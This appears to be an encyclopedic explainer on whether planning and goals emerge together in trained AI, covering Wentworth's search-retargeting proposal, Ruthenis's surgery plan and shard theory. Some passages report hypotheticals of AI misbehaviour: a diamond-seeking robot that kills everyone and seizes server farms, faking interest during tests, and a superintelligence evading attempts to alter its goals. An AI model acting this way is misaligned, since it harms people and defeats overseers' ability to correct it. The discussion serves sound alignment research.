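# Whether Planning Ability and Goals Develop Together or One After the Other in Trained AI Systems

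## Retargeting a search process, and the order of learning it assumes

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to aim at what their developers or users intend. One proposal for doing this rests on a guess that training will eventually give a neural network a planning process that can work toward almost any outcome. Planning means choosing actions by first working out their consequences in a model of the world. If such a process exists and researchers can find it, they could change the outcome it plans for and leave most of the rest of the network unchanged.

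Whether retargeting a search process would work depends partly on the order in which a network learns things. If the network learns to plan before it has any goals, people might be able to supply the goal themselves. But planning might instead develop within habits that already favour some outcomes over others, and anyone editing the network would then have to deal with its existing goals.

### How training shapes a network

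A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training algorithm sets the weights. In training by prediction, the network receives part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The algorithm computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The algorithm then calculates how to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and goes on to the next piece of text.

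In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a network takes actions, such as steering a vehicle through a simulated town, and a scoring rule gives them a numerical score. In simple versions of the method, the algorithm makes actions more probable if they preceded a better-than-usual score and less probable if they preceded a worse one. Developers of chat assistants train the network on prediction first and then by reward.

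Developers choose the loss or the reward, but they do not write an aim into the network. Suppose the reward in the simulated town is for reaching the harbour, where a tall crane always stands. After training, the vehicle reaches the harbour nearly every time. The network may be planning a route to the harbour or to the crane. Or it may not plan at all and rely only on many heuristics, which are learned rules that respond to a kind of situation with a kind of action, such as turning left at the church. The score is the same in each case. A network may end up aiming at something other than what its training rewarded, a risk that alignment researchers call the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is to choose a reward or an aim that people would be content to see achieved.

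Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what happens between a network's input and its output. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries information such as the vehicle's distance from the harbour. Other tools change the network, such as ROME, which edits single facts in a language model and can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

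### Wentworth's proposal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth complained that his colleagues often described an elaborate scheme for aligning an AI and then added that it would work much better with good interpretability tools. He asked what good enough tools could do without the scheme. His answer, to "just retarget the search", depends on two assumptions.

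One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds and machines will come to describe the world with roughly the same high-level concepts. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023), a later restatement of the proposal, divides the hypothesis into three claims: that distant things affect an observer only through a small summary of their details, that many kinds of system arrive at the same summaries, and that humans are among those systems, so a network would find everyday human concepts too. The hypothesis requires more than a network that predicts well. As Wentworth pointed out in *Alignment By Default*, a low-level physical model of a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, but its predictive power does not show which features of the model are the trees. His proposal needs a network in which some identifiable part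 stands for "tree", and another for "what the user intends" or "human values".

The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search process that can take any of a wide range of targets. Wentworth took this from an existing argument about learned optimisers, but the usual definition of an optimiser doesn't include the replaceable objective that Wentworth needs. Evan Hubinger, one of the people who developed that argument, told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, that a system is an optimiser if it internally does some sort of search according to some objective. A system could meet that definition with one objective that nobody can alter.

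Given both assumptions, the procedure has three steps. Researchers find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, find the search process, and then rewire the search, or set its input, so that it works toward that concept. According to the 2023 restatement, this requires tools that can break the AI's internal logic into parts and translate it, establish what each important variable refers to in the outside world, and edit the logic cleanly. Such tools would have to do much more than a probe does. A commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* wondered whether anyone could edit a search the way ROME edits a fact, and someone replying further down the thread did not expect such methods to just work.

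Wentworth expected complications because the network may have no concept for the desired aim. Researchers would then have to write the aim out in the concepts it does have. In an example the restatement borrows from Plato, the network has no concept of a human but does have "feathers" and "bipedal". Researchers might then ask for at least one featherless biped, and a plucked chicken would satisfy the request. Closing each such loophole adds a clause, so the description gets longer when the network shares fewer of the relevant human concepts. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

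He did not think the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a system that capable could still cause a catastrophe if it were aimed at almost the right thing. He claimed that the method removes the inner alignment problem, since people set the internal aim directly, but does not solve the outer alignment problem. He also suggested that if training never produces a retargetable search, the resulting system may not be so dangerous. This holds only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which he offered as a possibility and did not argue for.

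One complication Wentworth raises is timing. Researchers would probably have to retarget the search regularly during training, "even when the search is only partly-formed", to avoid ending up with a misaligned AI before they retarget it. He counted this among the details that seemed relatively straightforward. But if an unfinished search can already be directed at the wrong goal, then the system is acquiring goals while the search is still forming, and there may be no point in training when a single edit would be enough.

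### What counts as search, a target and a goal

Many readers misunderstood what Wentworth meant by search, and within a week he published *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* to explain. He meant something closer to how a person plans a trip to the grocery store than to what readers had pictured, a process that generates whole plans more or less at random and discards the bad ones. A person with a tight calendar considers the time first, leaves the choice of shop for later because there are shops everywhere, and puts the trip at the end of the day because frozen food has to get home quickly. The person never lists complete trips and compares them. Wentworth's definition therefore leaves the inner method open. A general-purpose search takes a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it, or that does well by the standard the problem sets.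 It need not handle every possible problem, which would be computationally infeasible.

Thane Ruthenis, in *Value Formation* (2022), put nearly the same idea in the form of a function. Let *M* be the current state of the system's world model, the part that predicts what will happen, including what its own actions will cause. Let *T* be a target, meaning some variables in that model together with the values they should take. The search *S* returns actions:

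*S*(*M*, *T*) = *a*

where *a* is the set of actions that, if the system took them in the modelled world, would bring those variables as close to the desired values as its options allow. The search works on the model and never on the world itself, so its plans are only as good as the model.

A policy with one built-in target has a simpler form, *π*(*M*) = *a*, which maps situations to actions without taking *T* as an input. The policy might be a general search that always receives the same target, so that *π*(*M*) = *S*(*M*, *T*₀). Or it might be a set of rules that all serve *T*₀ without mentioning it. The two can return identical actions in the situations that came up in training, but *T*₀ can be replaced only in the general search, because the rules don't contain it as a separate part.

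A system can have an adjustable aim without being a search process. A thermostat, for example, can be set to 18 degrees or to 22, but it has no world model and does not work out consequences. It is a heuristic with one adjustable number, and it switches the heating on when the reading is below that number.

The next example is a route-finder that has a map of the town and always plans a way to the harbour. It can plan, because when a roadblock appears on the map, it finds a way round. Its target, meaning the outcome a planner is working toward at a given moment, is the harbour wherever in town it starts. This gives it a goal in the sense that matters for the question of order, which is a target, or a standing preference among outcomes, that the system itself brings to many situations.

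A route-finder that accepts any destination uses the same map, and perhaps the same method, for every trip. It has no goal, and it returns nothing until someone enters an address, which then serves as its target for that one trip. How general a search is will always be a matter of degree, and this one is general only within a narrow domain, because it can plan only routes.

Commenting on *What's General-Purpose Search*, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is too broad. The standard formula for fitting a straight line to data also takes any problem of a certain kind and returns the solution, and few people would call that searching. He would reserve the word for processes that generate proposals and then evaluate them. In the same thread, Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, asked why Wentworth did not just call it general-purpose planning. Sourbut's objection matters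 to anyone looking for a search process inside a network, because it affects what would count as finding one. It matters less for retargeting, which needs a component that takes in a target and returns a plan for it, however the plan is produced.

A search also creates targets of its own as it runs. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program may first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento by calling the same search with a nearer destination. Sacramento is then only a temporary target. This complicates the idea of changing "the" target, as an exchange between Wentworth and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, showed in the comments under the original proposal. Shah distinguished a system that is a search for one objective from a system that contains a search routine and has another part that decides which problems to give it. He had assumed that Wentworth meant the first,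 since a search routine alone has no objective of its own to replace. Wentworth meant roughly the second. He wanted to retarget the "outermost call", the problem that all the smaller problems serve, while still letting the search create sub-problems.

Shah found this architecture plausible, though he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on. He had also pointed out that something in such a system already decides what the outermost problem is, and asked why, if that part can be replaced with a fixed concept without crippling the system, training had not replaced it with the concept of reward.

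### Ruthenis's timed version

In Ruthenis's model, an agent starts with a good world model and a large set of heuristics. The heuristics do much better than chance, securing perhaps half of the possible reward, but the environment is too varied for fixed rules, so training builds a general-purpose search. Connecting the search directly to the reward would lower performance, because it would bypass the heuristics, which include know-how that the world model lacks. Since training makes only changes that help immediately, it never makes that connection, which is why Ruthenis cares about timing.

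In the model, the heuristics instead come to control the search. They determine which problems it works on, as when a person in pain can think only of how to stop it. They also bias how it runs, as when fear of something keeps plans that involve it from coming to mind, and they override its results, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat regardless of what they had meant to do. Ruthenis calls each heuristic a proto-value because it tends to bring about a particular outcome and so contains the beginnings of a goal. As the search grows stronger, it identifies the heuristics' purposes and merges these into fewer, broader ones.

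The result of the merging depends on accidents of sequence. Ruthenis imagines a person who likes pictures of spiders and facts about spiders, and who also has a strong urge to flee from any spider nearby. In a country with few spiders, the person concludes "I like spiders", and the fear comes as a shock after a move abroad. Someone who had met all three reactions from the start would have settled on something more lukewarm. Ruthenis came to doubt that anyone could arrange a network's early heuristics so that they would reliably merge into something safe. He proposed to cut in before the merging starts:

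1. Train an AI up to the point where general-purpose search forms.
2. Find a way to tell the heuristics, with their proto-values, apart from the world model and the search.
3. Remove every proto-value, and accept the loss of know-how that goes with it.
4. Locate human values or corrigibility in the world model. (Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction from people; Ruthenis thought it the likelier choice.)
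5. Connect the search directly to that concept.
6. Let the system develop further, with the search building new heuristics to replace the lost ones.

The cut has to come just after the search appears, "and ideally not a moment later". Ruthenis considered but rejected waiting until the AI had merged its own values and then swapping in a different goal, arguing that by then the system would be superintelligent and would get round any attempt to alter it.

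The plan does not require a blank network. In Ruthenis's own model, heuristics come before search and pull toward outcomes from the beginning, which is why step 3 removes them. The plan does need a stage when the search is already general, the pulls are still scattered, and somebody can tell the two apart. Step 2 carries most of the risk, and there he deliberately leaves open where in the network the search forms. He lists three candidates: the mechanism that settles conflicts between heuristics, the inside of a single heuristic, and the world model, perhaps as part of the network's model of a human being. A search that formed inside the world model might survive the removal of the heuristics, but it is hard to see how one that formed inside a heuristic could. A critic in the comments thought that general search probably comes from heuristics that control planning machinery, in which case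 step 1 has no clean stopping point.

### Three orders, and a separate question

A network may develop general-purpose search before any goal of its own has settled. During this goal-free stage of training, it would be like a route-finder that can plan a route to any destination but hasn't yet been given an address. Ruthenis's surgery depends on this order or something close to it.

Goals may develop before planning. Training by reward could give a network heuristics that reliably favor the same outcome across many situations, long before it can work out consequences. Planning would then develop as a better way to reach that outcome.

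Planning ability and goals may instead develop together, as shard theory and related accounts predict. In these accounts, each extension of planning develops because it serves a motivation the system already has, and those motivations broaden as the planning does.

The boundary between "search first" and "both together" is not sharp, because it depends on how widely a heuristic must influence behavior before it counts as a goal. A tendency to stop and stare only in front of doughnut shops is too narrow to count, but a liking for sweet things that shapes where a person lives and whom they visit clearly counts. Two people who draw the line at different points between these could watch the same training run and disagree about whether it had a goal-free stage.

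When planning ability and goals develop is a separate question from how they are connected afterwards, although discussions of retargeting often treat the two as one. A search is separable if its target can be changed without making it search less well. A search that developed before goals may not be separable, and one that developed alongside goals may be. Four possible histories of a route-finder show this. All four resulting programs now drive to the harbour equally well.

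| | Separable: a new target leaves the search as good as before | Not separable: a new target spoils the search |
|---|---|---|
| **Search came before any goal** | The program learned to reach any address. Later it acquired the harbour as its standing destination. | The program learned to reach any address. After years of harbour trips, shortcuts that work only for the harbour have replaced its general method. |
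| **Search did not come before goals** | The program learned to plan only on trips to the harbour, but its method compares distances to whatever place a single variable holds. | The program began as a set of turning rules that lead to the harbour. It learned to look several junctions ahead by following those rules in its head. |

The program that now relies on its shortcuts went through a stage without a goal, during which an engineer could have given it any destination, but it is now too late to do so. The program with the single variable never had such a stage, yet an engineer can redirect it at any time by changing that variable.

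A search process can also be only partly separable from its target. Another commenter on Wentworth's proposal imagined retargeting Stockfish, a strong chess program, to have as many pawns as possible. The part that explores sequences of moves would carry over, but the rules for judging who is likely to win would not, and the stored tables of solved endgames would be useless. People disagree about how much efficient search depends on such target-specific aids.

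People are hard to place under the column headings. Wentworth observed that a colleague of his had, within a couple of years, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and dealt with neighbours' complaints about a party. He took this as evidence that human planning can be directed at nearly any target. He expected that someone with full access to a person's brain could fix that person's planning on a single target, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. Shah expected that this could not easily be done. Their disagreement did not depend on whether people plan before they have goals. The colleague's record does not settle their disagreement either, because he kept his own goals while doing each job, so it does not show whether a person's ultimate goal can be replaced.

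The two questions therefore need different evidence. If an experimenter edits a finished network and it plans just as well for a new target, this shows that its search is separable, but not the order in which search and goals developed. Establishing the order requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at successive points in training. Each checkpoint would be tested for how wide a range of supplied targets it can plan for, and for how consistently it favors one outcome across different situations when no target is supplied. During a goal-free stage, successive checkpoints would already plan for a wide range of targets but show only a weak preference of their own. Ruthenis's surgery requires such a stage and a search that is separable during it, whereas Wentworth's repeated retargeting might require only separability.

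## How shard theory has planning grow out of reinforced heuristics

According to shard theory, reward first builds heuristics that pull a system toward particular outcomes. Planning then develops out of these heuristics because it helps bring about the same outcomes. If motivation always comes before the planning that serves it, as the theory holds, there is reason to expect that no series of checkpoints will show a stage where the system can plan but has no goals.

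Shard theory began as a theory about people. In a 2023 AXRP interview with Quintin Pope, one of its originators, the host described it as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in a sequence of posts, including one in which Pope and Alex Turner describe how a baby might come to value juice.

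A shard is a set of influences on decisions, learned from similar past rewards and active only in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers a reward in the brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that came before the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The resulting shard influences later decisions only when friends are involved.

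### The baby and the juice

Shard theory assumes that a newborn has a few reflexes, some fixed reward circuits that respond to things like sugar, and a cortex whose connections start out more or less random. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) gives the example of a baby whose flailing happens to bring a lollipop to his tongue. The sugar activates his reward circuits, which strengthen whatever computations had just started running. Those computations become more likely to run in similar conditions, so the baby is more likely to reach for the next bright red disk he sees. Heuristics can also combine. If crying brought the lollipop close enough to grab, the reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing.

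Pope and Turner's baby has learned in this way to grab and drink any juice she sees in front of her. She does this without working out what will happen. Meanwhile, her brain is learning to predict what she will see and feel next. This learning needs no reward, because the next moment shows whether the prediction was right. It gives her a rough world model that lets her represent juice that is within reach but behind her.

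The baby happens to turn around when her world model places juice behind her. She sees the juice, which triggers her existing heuristic of grabbing it, and she drinks. The reward strengthens turning around as well as grabbing. After enough repetitions, she turns around because her world model places juice behind her, even though she can't see any, so the concept of juice now triggers a heuristic that used to depend on seeing it.

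Pope and Turner introduce "proto-planning subshards", a subshard being one of the small rules that make up a shard. In their example, a baby's rule is to execute motor command 5214 if the world model predicts that it will bring a juice pouch into view. This is a minimal form of planning, since the baby acts because of a predicted consequence. But the rule works toward only one outcome, and changing that outcome would mean rewriting the rule.

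By this step, predictive learning has already taught the brain what each motor command leads to. That knowledge is most of what planning needs, so reward only has to connect the prediction to the action.

By now the baby has many shards, because the human reward system responds to many things, and the shards' rules conflict. If she turned toward the juice, then back toward a friendly adult, then toward the juice again, she would reach neither. Learning reduces this dithering, and the brain acquires a crude planner that settles on one coherent course. Pope and Turner describe the shards as "bidding" for plans, a metaphor for how strongly they influence which plan is chosen. When the juice shard is active, it makes plans that the world model predicts will involve drinking juice more likely, and perhaps makes other plans less likely.

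In this account, the baby never has a planner with nothing to plan for. But the account is only a sketch of how learning might go, and observations of real animals and children could contradict it. It also has a weak point in how it divides the work between prediction and reward. A world model that predicts the result of any motor command can already predict outcomes the baby doesn't care about. To get a general search from such a model, the brain needs only a routine that tries out commands in imagination and keeps the one whose result matches a target. Pope and Turner instead describe reward as training the baby to use the model for one outcome at a time. Whether a general routine could develop first depends on what can strengthen it.

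### A robot that learns to value diamonds

Shard theorists think the human case is informative about AI because brains and neural networks both start out more or less random and change through many small updates, some from prediction and some from reward. Turner wrote a version of the story for AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He invented the details and did not offer the story as a forecast; he thought language modelling was more likely than training by reward to lead to general AI. He wanted to show that ordinary training could plausibly give an AI one chosen goal. The AI in the story kills everyone, but Turner still counts the story as a success because the AI goes on to make a great many diamonds, which was the chosen goal.

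The AI is a robot whose network has already learned to predict a large body of data and to imitate people in simulations. Some of those people were walking toward diamonds because they wanted them, so the network has a concept of a diamond before it gets any reward. The trainers put the robot near a diamond and reward it for approaching. The easiest change to the network that earns more reward connects this concept to a movement the robot can already make, so it learns a rule like "if a diamond is near, approach it".

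The robot might have learned to approach anything shiny instead. To prevent this, the trainers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object, and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner thinks the robot can't fake an interest in diamonds during these early tests, because it has not yet learned to connect its thinking from one moment to the next and does not know that anyone is training it.

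Turner expects the network to acquire planning subroutines shortly after the diamond shard forms, unless prediction and imitation have already supplied them. Within the shard, rules that make the robot pursue diamonds more aggressively are rewarded more often and come to dominate. The trainers encourage this with lotteries. For example, they might offer the robot a choice between two certain diamonds and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for choosing the gamble.

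The trainers also make the tasks harder, going from walking up to a diamond to winning chess games and getting through real mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Suppose the robot solves a new maze. It probably knew from the start that there was a diamond at the far end, so the diamond shard was guiding the moves that led to the reward. The update strengthens that shard and the heuristics that dealt with the maze, and it may also create a separate maze-solving shard. Because every task has a diamond and only some have mazes, the diamond shard gains the most overall and becomes active in a growing range of situations.

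The same updates also extend the robot's planning. Simple rules begin to feed into one another, and Turner imagines that one of them might eventually start a search four steps deep and store the results in memory. In a footnote, he calls the result an "internal API" for planning, after the standard interfaces that let one part of a program call on another. Some part of the network proposes a rough plan, the world model predicts what would follow, and the diamond shard modifies the plan until the predicted outcome contains more diamonds. Because the shard can do this with any plan the world model can represent, the robot can decide to take over server farms even though no reward strengthened a rule about server farms.

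The footnote describes something close to the general search that Wentworth hoped to find, with the shard supplying the target. Turner cautioned that this general intelligence would turn out to consist of interwoven heuristics, just as a rock turns out on close inspection to consist of atoms. He did not say whether the planner would still work if someone connected it to a different shard.

One critic of the diamond plan expected it to produce only an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds. The critic argued that if the trainers added tasks that required real thinking, the rewards would start to promote other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that this did not seem like a big problem. Their dispute over whether the robot would end up wanting diamonds matters more for choosing an AI's goals than for whether planning and goals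 develop together, since on both views the robot acquires motivations as it learns to think.

Another doubt does affect the order. The diamond story depends on early learning influencing what the network learns later, and a commenter on Turner's post was unsure that this happens in very large networks. Gradient descent, the usual method for calculating updates, changes such a network only slightly at each step and strengthens everything that would have helped, not just the shard that formed first. The commenter allowed that large networks also train on more data, which might preserve the effect. If the doubt is justified, reward would strengthen any rudimentary planning in the network from the start, alongside the simple approach rules. Planning and motivation would then develop together rather than in the clear sequence Turner describes.

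Turner cited some evidence that the order of learning is stable across networks. *Let's Agree to Agree*, a paper on classification, found that networks with different architectures learn the examples in standard datasets in a similar order. He took this to mean that experiments on today's systems could tell us about the early training of much larger ones. The finding supports using small networks to study whether planning or goals come first, but a consistent order in image classification does not answer that question.

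### The argument from credit assignment

The baby and the robot both illustrate an argument about credit assignment, which is the process that determines what a learning system strengthens after a reward. In its barest form the argument runs as follows:

1. Reward strengthens a computation only if that computation influenced the actions that led to the reward.
2. A planner influences actions only when it is working toward some target.
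3. Therefore reward strengthens a planner only while the planner is working toward some target, and reward alone never builds a planner that serves nothing.

The claim that reward strengthens only the computations that contributed to an action is almost exactly true for networks trained by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the probability of the actions taken. If the change would have had no effect, the reward leaves that weight as it was. A planner that didn't affect the action could still change by accident if it shared weights with a part of the network that did, but nothing would steer those changes toward better planning.

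The claim is much looser for brains. Udell supposes that the reward circuits might use a crude rule that strengthens whatever ran during the last thirty seconds and was not running just before. This rule would also strengthen random twitches and could strengthen idle planning. He expects the twitches to gain little in the long run because they come before bad outcomes as often as good ones, and the same should hold for a planner with no effect on behaviour. Older people also get better at noticing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward or punishment. Udell admits that this is a harder problem for the theory and that he has no tidy explanation for it. If people can improve their judgement that way, they might also improve their planning that way.

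Almost by definition, a planner needs a target to influence action, since a search without a target returns no plan. But the target doesn't have to be the system's own. Suppose trainers reward a vehicle for reaching whichever address they display on a screen, and the address changes on every trip. The planner always has a target and influences the vehicle's actions, so reward can strengthen it, yet the vehicle develops no standing preference for any destination. The argument from credit assignment allows for this case, so to rule out a goal-free stage, shard theorists must add that the targets come from shards, as they do for the baby and the robot.

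A small calculation makes the argument more precise. It is this reference's own illustration, and no shard theorist is responsible for it. Take a system that chooses between turning around and staying put. Let *p*(*θ*) be the output of its planner, where *θ* is one of the planner's weights, and let *w* be the strength of the connection from the planner to the choice. The system's preference for turning is

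*z* = *w* · *p*(*θ*)

and it turns with probability *q* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), so that *z* = 0 gives an even chance. In the simplest kind of training by reward, the algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the reward *R* and to the effect of that weight on the log-probability of the action taken. For the planner's weight this comes to

Δ*θ* = *η* · *R* · (*a* − *q*) · *w* · *p*′(*θ*)

Here *η* is the step size, *a* is 1 if the system turned and 0 if it stayed, and *p*′(*θ*) is the rate at which the planner's output changes with *θ*. The connection strength *w* multiplies everything else, so at *w* = 0 the planner learns nothing, however large the reward. With the other factors equal, as they nearly are while *p* is close to zero, the planner learns fifty times as fast at *w* = 0.5 as at *w* = 0.01. Once *p* has reached 1, the ratio after a rewarded turn is about 38, because the system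 with the stronger connection already turns more often, which reduces its update.

The connection's update is Δ*w* = *η* · *R* · (*a* − *q*) · *p*(*θ*). The connection grows only if the planner already produces some output, just as the planner improves only if it is already connected. In the simplest case, where *p*(*θ*) = *θ*, each small update adds almost the same amount to *p*² as to *w*², so the difference between them stays nearly constant. If the planner starts at *p* = 0 with a connection of 0.1, then by the time *p* reaches 1, *w* is slightly more than 1. Reward alone therefore can't turn a weak planner into a strong one and leave it unconnected to behaviour.

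This result fails when another training signal also shapes the planner. Suppose the network also learns by prediction, and its predictions get better when *p* gets better. The update to *θ* then has a second term that does not contain *w*, so the planner can improve even at *w* = 0. The systems that shard theorists care about most always have a second signal. Both the baby and the robot learn by prediction, and according to Udell, reward alone is too sparse to bring a randomly initialised network to significant abilities in a complex environment.

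For these systems, the argument shows only that reward does not help develop an idle planner. Training on prediction might still build one. If it did, the planner might not stay idle for long once training by reward began, because *w* grows at a rate proportional to *p*. With other factors equal, a planner with an output of 3 would gain influence over behaviour a hundred times as fast as one with an output of 0.03, in whatever direction the reward favoured.

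### Foster's view that planning has no algorithm of its own

Charles Foster, who wrote the *Shard Theory* sequence with Pope, Turner and Logan Smith, makes a stronger claim. He thinks deliberate planning is a chain of steps that are not themselves deliberate, linked by working memory. Each step is a quick learned response to what is in working memory, and its result goes back into working memory and triggers the next step. On this view, no compact algorithm corresponds to general-purpose search.

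Wentworth treats planning a trip to the grocery store as an example of one general method for solving problems. Foster would presumably see it as a series of habits of thought about calendars, shops and freezers, which the person picked up separately and can now string together. A person who had never dealt with frozen food would plan the trip worse, even if they had every general method.

Foster's main reason is that effective search needs an enormous amount of stored knowledge. Some of this is declarative, such as knowing that ice cream melts, and some is procedural, such as knowing how to rearrange a busy day. He describes the mind as one large net of connections in which each neuron learns to fire at the right time relative to its neighbours, without any information about what its inputs mean. In such a net, heuristics for planning can't be separated from heuristics for dealing with people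 or judging beauty, because they all drive one another.

If he is right, there is no clear answer to whether planning develops before goals, because a network never develops a separate planner. Its planning would improve unevenly, in one area after another, as it gained experience in each, and its motivations would be part of the same connections. Ruthenis's surgery would also have little hope of working, since it requires removing the motivations while keeping the search. Ruthenis told Foster that a fairly simple search algorithm, distinct from the world model, draws on the model's declarative knowledge. He added that the algorithm can't use procedural knowledge until it has transferred that knowledge into the model.

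People sympathetic to shard theory disagree about how much of the world model shards share. One commenter proposed that each shard contains its own small world model, so that a memory of licking juice and finding it sweet is both a tiny world model and part of a shard. Udell leaves the question open. Shards have a common world model to the extent that they share the parts of the network that detect features of the world. To the extent that they don't, each has its own model, which guides behaviour only when that shard is active. A planner that works for any target is easier to imagine with a shared model, because with separate models, a plan involving both juice and good manners would need two shards whose models had never been joined.

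Turner's planning API is hard to reconcile with the most extreme version of Foster's view. If many shards use the same planner, then part of the planning does not belong to any one of them. Shard theorists can disagree about this and still agree that motivations come first, but then they have no shared prediction about whether a finished planner could be separated from the goals it developed with.

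### What happens between simple shards and capable planners

The best-known complaint about shard theory is that it leaves out the most important part, which is how simple shards develop into agents. In one critic's summary, the theory starts with very simple shards, such as a rule for walking to a nearby diamond, and ends with competing shards that seem best described as rational agents, with beliefs and desires, that negotiate with one another. Everyone already expected an AI to begin as a bundle of crude heuristics and end as a capable agent, and the puzzle was how it got from one to the other. Shard theory seemed to reproduce that puzzle on a smaller scale within the AI.

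Udell's overview is open to this charge. He describes a simple shard as a circuit that responds to a certain input with a fixed sequence of behaviour, and warns that it is not an intelligent planner. A few paragraphs later, he describes a grown man's shards as clever enough to scheme against one another. The man turns down his best law school offer because his other shards foresee that going there would strengthen an egotistical one. In between, Udell says that the shards have become larger, with richer world models and a wider range of triggers, but he does not explain how a fixed sequence of behaviour became able to foresee anything.

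Turner conceded much of this. He thought the gap was somewhat smaller than the critic claimed but still substantial. He answered that the passage about the baby and the juice fills part of it, since there the simple rules attach to the world model and then begin to use its predictions. He also said that shards are not quite best described as rational agents, though he was confused about how they are and aren't like agents. He was trying to sketch in pseudocode how a shard-based planner that can think about its own thinking might work.

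One such sketch covers an agent with a single diamond shard. The agent starts from a plan to do nothing. Its world model predicts the consequences, and the diamond shard scores them. The world model then suggests five modifications, and the agent adopts the first one that raises the score. It repeats this until no suggestion helps, then carries out the plan. The sketch shows how a shard could direct a planner, but not how training would produce one, because it assumes the loop that proposes and compares plans. It also leaves out the bidding, since there is only one shard. The same loop would run with a different scoring function in place of the diamond shard, so a planner built like this would be separable from its goal, whichever developed first.

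Another critic objected that shard theory is hardly a theory and mostly restates the common assumption that a network is a set of heuristics. The critic found this frustrating because a version of the idea could have been useful. Small heuristics might combine into larger units, and these into still larger ones that are increasingly directed at goals, which would give a gradual path from heuristic to agent. Pope and Turner had instead stressed how simple most shards are, and estimated that they are "optimizers" only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. Turner answered that the shard view, as he understood it, focuses on how intelligence is built from smaller shards and how those shards develop over time. He said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. He had also turned to experiments because he had not yet confirmed even the basic suspicion that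 real systems develop several shards for different situations.

Comparing three rules from the shard theorists' own examples helps locate the gap. The baby's first rule goes from a sight to an action: she sees juice and grabs it. Her proto-planning rule goes from a prediction to an action: she predicts that a movement will bring juice into view, so she makes it. Turner elsewhere imagines a third rule, for someone who values candy. When that person is hungry and low on sugar, and the plan in mind would make candy obtainable, the rule makes getting candy a subgoal for the planner. This requires a planner that can be given targets, whereas the proto-planning rule has its target built in. Between the second rule and the third, the system must have acquired a general search, and neither the baby example nor the robot example describes the rewards that would build it.

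The gap does not undermine the claim that something with a pull comes before planning, since simple rules that favour juice or diamonds come first in either case. But a pull is not yet a goal, meaning a preference that the system applies in many situations. The baby's juice rules might still be active only near juice when her planner becomes able to accept any target. She would then be in a goal-free stage, with plenty of motivations but no goal. Ruthenis, who also starts from heuristics, expects something like this in AI. The robot avoids this stage only because Turner gives it a diamond at the end of every task, so each reward both widens the shard and improves the planning. With a different reward in every task, the planning might well have widened first.

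## A distinct search algorithm that arrives after the heuristics

Shard theory's examples do not explain how a rule with one built-in outcome develops into a planner that accepts any target. To explain this, Ruthenis proposes that training builds a separate search algorithm after the heuristics are in place. He expects the algorithm to be roughly the same for all goals and world models. He still considers shard theory basically correct, and *Value Formation* agrees with it that motivations come before planning, but he differs in treating the planner as distinct from those motivations.

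### From scattered heuristics to a search

In this model, a heuristic is a function that looks at one part of the world model and recommends an action:

*h*(*m*) = *a*

where *m* is the part of the model that the heuristic responds to. Early in training, the network has no single world model. A circuit that detects cats has learned what cats look like, a circuit that detects mice has learned about mice, and neither has access to what the other has learned. But a cat nearby changes the chance that a mouse is nearby, so a network that pools this knowledge makes better predictions. Ruthenis expects training to join the fragments into one shared model for that reason.

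Heuristics also conflict. One might steer a vehicle left at the church while another steers it right, away from a lorry. Ruthenis supposes that training creates a shared channel where each heuristic registers how strongly it is active, and that some function of these strengths determines the action. The strengths need not be on a common scale. A heuristic whose strength runs from 0 to 10 will always lose to one whose strength runs from 30 to 500. The channel also lets a heuristic respond to another's signal instead of detecting the same features again.

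Ruthenis thinks nothing pushes heuristics to become easier to read, so each keeps its own idiosyncratic workings, with no summary of what it does or brings about. Turner doubted this, because a network that learns to predict its own later activity would also learn to predict its heuristics, which should push them toward a common format. Ruthenis answered that such a network would model its heuristics from their behaviour, and that this would not put a readable description inside any of them.

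The search forms because fixed rules are not enough. In a comment under *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Ruthenis pointed out that agents often face situations for which they could not have memorised even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to become general. When the search appears, training can easily connect it to the world model and the conflict channel, because both have consistent formats. The search can then use the network's information about the world and detect how strongly each heuristic is active, but not why.

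### Skill that the search cannot read

Ruthenis illustrates the difference between stored skill and explicit knowledge with a person resting at night in an unfamiliar forest. The person hears crunching sounds nearby, and a heuristic makes them suddenly alert and ready to fight, though they may not know why. The skill is useful, but it operates only when they are in that situation or vividly imagine it.

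Suppose an animal then attacks, and the person works out what the sounds meant. They can now use that knowledge in advance, by camping away from a noisy waterfall so that they can hear what is around them. They can also warn a child who has never slept in a forest. If they ask what the alertness was for, they may conclude that it protected them from ambush. If they then aim to avoid ambush, they would also watch for strange smells and movement in the grass, although no heuristic had ever made them do so. They could also ignore the alarm in a forest they know has no predators.

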